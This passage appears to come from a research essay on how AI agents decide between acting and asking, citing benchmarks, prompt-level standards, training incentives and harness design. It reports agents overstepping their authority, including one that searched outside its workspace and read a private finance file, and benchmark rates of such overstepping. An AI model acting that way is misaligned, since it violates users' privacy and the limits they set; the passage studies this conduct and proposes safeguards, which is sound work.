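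Implicit Intelligence is only limited evidence against strictness. Agents that added nothing to the user's words would fail many of its scenarios, but part of the problem was that the agents had not checked the facts. Checking whether a file has a backup changes nothing, and an agent can collect the facts it needs to apply the necessity test without violating it. Some of the hidden requirements are also limits on what the agent may do, such as not deleting documents that have no backup, and a strict agent that read the folder first would respect them.

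There are also limits on what an agent may read. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the user asked for a sales-type target figure in the agent's workspace, and Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file. Qu and colleagues also count reading a password file without authority as overstepping. An agent on the team drive may open the folders it is considering for deletion, but the instruction gives it no reason to read the user's messages to her manager.

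The test of reasonable understanding is also harder to score, because whether a booking agent needs the name of the city is a matter of opinion. Pochampally's students show how much opinions can vary even among people with similar training. A developer who adopts this looser test will need more human judges and get less certain results, which makes it harder to tell whether a new model is better than the last.

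### Why a stated standard does not ensure the conduct

A model may fail to apply the right test even when its developer has written it down. Ignorance of the rule is probably not the main reason, since three of the models in DelegationBench chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97 per cent of the time when a written policy settled the matter. With working tools, they also made every decision correctly in 17 situations taken from a test of retail customer service. But those policies stated when to act. Instructions such as "control side effects" and "be reasonable" leave the model to work out what they require in the middle of a task, and agents often fail to do so.

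Putting the standard in the prompt, where the model will see it while it works, has had mixed results. A paragraph on what the user had consented to reduced overstepping in Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios, but a general checklist of fiduciary duties made no significant difference to the model that Liu tested in negotiations. The paragraph may have helped because it was about the particular task, but somebody has to write such a paragraph for each task.

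The rest of a model's training can also weaken the effect of a general document. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for completing tasks teaches it to act, and that developers should reward it for asking when the target is unclear and for acting when it is clear. They did not test this, but it fits the finding that a larger potential loss barely changed how often their agents acted, because an agent that has learned mainly to finish tasks has no reason to take more care when more could be lost.

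None of these experiments compared a model trained on a published standard with one trained without it, so they cannot show how much the standards affect behaviour. In AuthorizationBench, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic overstepped least, in 15.4 and 17.9 per cent of runs, compared with 19.7 per cent for Google's model and 23.7 per cent for Z.ai's. The standards may have contributed to this, but the four companies' models differ in too many other ways to tell.

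The harness, the software around the model, is another reason for the gap and the easiest one to change. A standard addressed to the model does not affect whether the harness lets it ask the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini ended 31.8 per cent of its runs with a question in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it. In OpenCode, the model more often stopped with a plan or a dry run. If it did that with the team drive, the user would get neither the space nor a question to answer.

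When an agent asks for permission more often, users also become more likely to approve its requests without reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission requests, though many of those requests were no doubt reasonable. A harness could ask only about purchases, other people's files and permanent deletions.

For the most damaging actions, Ji and colleagues recommend an operating-system check that would block a mass deletion until a person confirms it. The check would work whether the model had understood its instructions, misread them or ignored them.
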